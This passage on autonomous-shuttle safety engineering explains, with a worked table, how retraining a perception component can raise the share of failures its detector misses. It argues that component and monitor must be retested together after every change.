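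The shuttle could have the same problem at level 2. In a million hours, its component fails on 900 level 2 encounters. Suppose 810 of these failures are due to weather, and the detector catches them all with its rain gauge and visibility sensor. The other 90 failures involve people sitting upright on bicycles or in wheelchairs, and the detector misses 9 of these failures. Developers then retrain the component on thousands of images of rain and mist. The retrained component is much better in bad weather but slightly worse at recognising seated people.

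| Per million hours | Old component | New component, old miss rate assumed | New component, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather failures | 810 | 90 | 90 |
| Failures with seated people | 90 | 180 | 180 |
| All level 2 failures | 900 | 270 | 270 |
| Detector miss rate | 1% | 1% | 6.7% |
| Failures missed | 9 | 2.7 | 18 |
| Shuttle's total hazard rate | 93 | 87 | 102 |

The component fails 70% less often at level 2, yet the shuttle now exceeds its budget. The unchanged detector still misses 10% of failures with seated people. Even if retraining had left those failures at 90, the detector would have missed the same 9 as before, and the large improvement in bad weather would not have reduced the number of missed failures.

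Separate miss rates for each type of failure would have predicted the 18 misses correctly. They work well for screening new versions, but they can change too. Retraining might remove the failures with wheelchairs, which the detector usually catches, and leave those with unusual bicycles, which it usually misses. If the detector uses the component's internal features, retraining also changes the detector's input.

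The choice of training data can make the problem worse. Developers often collect images from encounters that triggered an alarm, because these are easy to find. The component then improves mainly where the detector already works. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that training on the monitor's alerts might similarly reduce the monitor's coverage further, but leave the question to future research. The shuttle's developers can reduce the risk by also training on failures from the random sample of recordings that people review, including failures that triggered no alarm.

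Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the component and monitor together after every change. For the shuttle, that means collecting another 299 failures at each of levels 2 to 4, all from the new component. Recordings on which only the old version failed no longer count. Failures also become harder to find as the component improves. At level 2, collecting 299 took about 30,000 staged or artificial encounters with the old component and would take about 100,000 with the new one.

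The cost is a reason to retrain less often and combine several improvements in one release. Until the new version's tests are complete, the operator can run it in the background on live camera images while the old version controls the shuttle. The safety evidence for the old version still applies if conditions on the route haven't changed. If they have, the shuttle needs attendants or a reduced service until the tests are complete.
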